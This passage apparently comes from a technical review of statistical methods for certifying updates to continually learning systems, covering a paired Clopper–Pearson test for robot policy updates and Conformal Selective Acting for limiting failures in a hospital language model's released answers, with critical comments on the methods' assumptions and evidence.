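In the experiments, the new version's success rate must beat the current one's by at least 5 percentage points on the new task. On each old task, it may be at most 5 points lower than that of a stored reference version. The test runs the two versions being compared in pairs of new episodes and counts how often each succeeds when the other fails. Clopper–Pearson limits on those two counts give an interval for the difference in success rates. If the interval doesn't show whether the new version meets these requirements, the robot keeps its current policy.

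The pairs matter because an update often leaves old skills unchanged, so the two versions seldom disagree. If they never disagree on an old task, the number of pairs needed to show this is:

| Test | From Hoeffding's inequality | From Clopper–Pearson limits |
|---|---|---|
| First update, three comparisons | 4,229 | 117 |
| Eighth update, ten comparisons | 8,519 | 222 |

The probability that the method ever accepts an update that breaks its requirements is at most δ. This assumes that the pairs for each task are IID given everything before the test, that the policies and scoring stay fixed during the test, and that the team sets the number of pairs in advance. A retry needs new episodes and its own share of δ. The guarantee does not cover tasks missing from the list or later changes in the environment.

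Ma and Wu tested the method in a simple simulation of pushing objects, with 32 learning runs of eight updates each. The method admitted 81 of the 256 updates when allowed up to 2,000 test episodes per update, and 229 when allowed 20,000. None of the admitted updates broke the requirements. The test based on Hoeffding's inequality admitted no updates at either limit. The simulation favoured the paired test, because one of the candidate updates always left old skills unchanged.

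When the decisions affected later learning, the paired test with 2,000 episodes missed 60% of the opportunities for a valid update, and the robots' final success rate was 59.6%. Robots that retrained on a mixture of old and new demonstrations, without any test, reached 100% with no forgetting. The 5% guarantee has to be checked by counting learning runs, and 32 runs without a violation give a 95% upper limit of 8.9% on the probability of a violation. Because this limit is above 5%, support for the guarantee comes more from the proof than from the experiment.

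An evaluator can apply the method to unsafe events by counting each episode without one as a success. But a tolerance of 5 points is far too coarse for a rare event. With a tolerance of 0.1 points, the first update would need about 6,000 pairs per comparison instead of 117, even if the two versions never disagreed.

### Conformal Selective Acting

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) controls what a changing model may release, instead of testing updates before they take effect. Its example is a hospital whose language model learns from local data every week. An automatic checker tests each answer, and a contract allows at most 5% of released answers to fail.

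The method, CSA for short, gives each answer an uncertainty score based on how much several sampled answers disagree. It releases the answer if the score is below a threshold. For each of 15 possible thresholds, it keeps a running score like the one for testing a 5% risk after every episode. Each answer that the threshold would release multiplies that score by

1 − λ(F − α),

where F is 1 if the answer fails and 0 otherwise, α is the permitted failure rate, and λ is a bet chosen from earlier results. As in that test, a threshold with a failure rate of α or more is unlikely ever to reach a large score. CSA certifies a threshold when its score is large enough and uses the loosest certified one.

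With 15 thresholds and δ = 5%, the score must reach 600. By the formula for λ, reaching 600 takes about 2,300 answers without a failure when α is 5%. Khosravi and Huo shorten the wait with a calibration phase before deployment.

Their theorem bounds the proportion of failures among released answers at all times simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The bound is α plus a margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of released answers, so early on it can be well above α. The model and the uncertainty score must be fixed before each answer is checked, and a looser threshold must never have a lower failure rate than a stricter one. In the simplest version, a safe threshold must stay safe as the model changes. An agent that becomes less safe as its memory grows, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, could violate this assumption. A second version discards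 its certificates at fixed times and re-establishes them, which takes about 100 to 400 answers each time.

The theorem concerns the average failure rate over everything released so far, which can hide a recent change. If 10,000 released answers had a failure rate of 1% and the next 1,000 a rate of 10%, the overall rate would be 1.8%, still well below 5%.

The failure rate among released answers never exceeded α in 480 replays of question-answering benchmarks or in 100 streams from models that kept learning. But Khosravi and Huo produced those 100 streams by reshuffling the answers from each of only five learning runs 20 times, so the streams provide little evidence about other learning runs.

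They also tested 16 settings with deliberately unfavourable orderings of the questions, and again found no violation in 160 streams. In nine of these settings, however, CSA released no answers, so it could not have exceeded the limit. This conflicts with the abstract's claim that CSA both met the limit and kept releasing answers in every setting.
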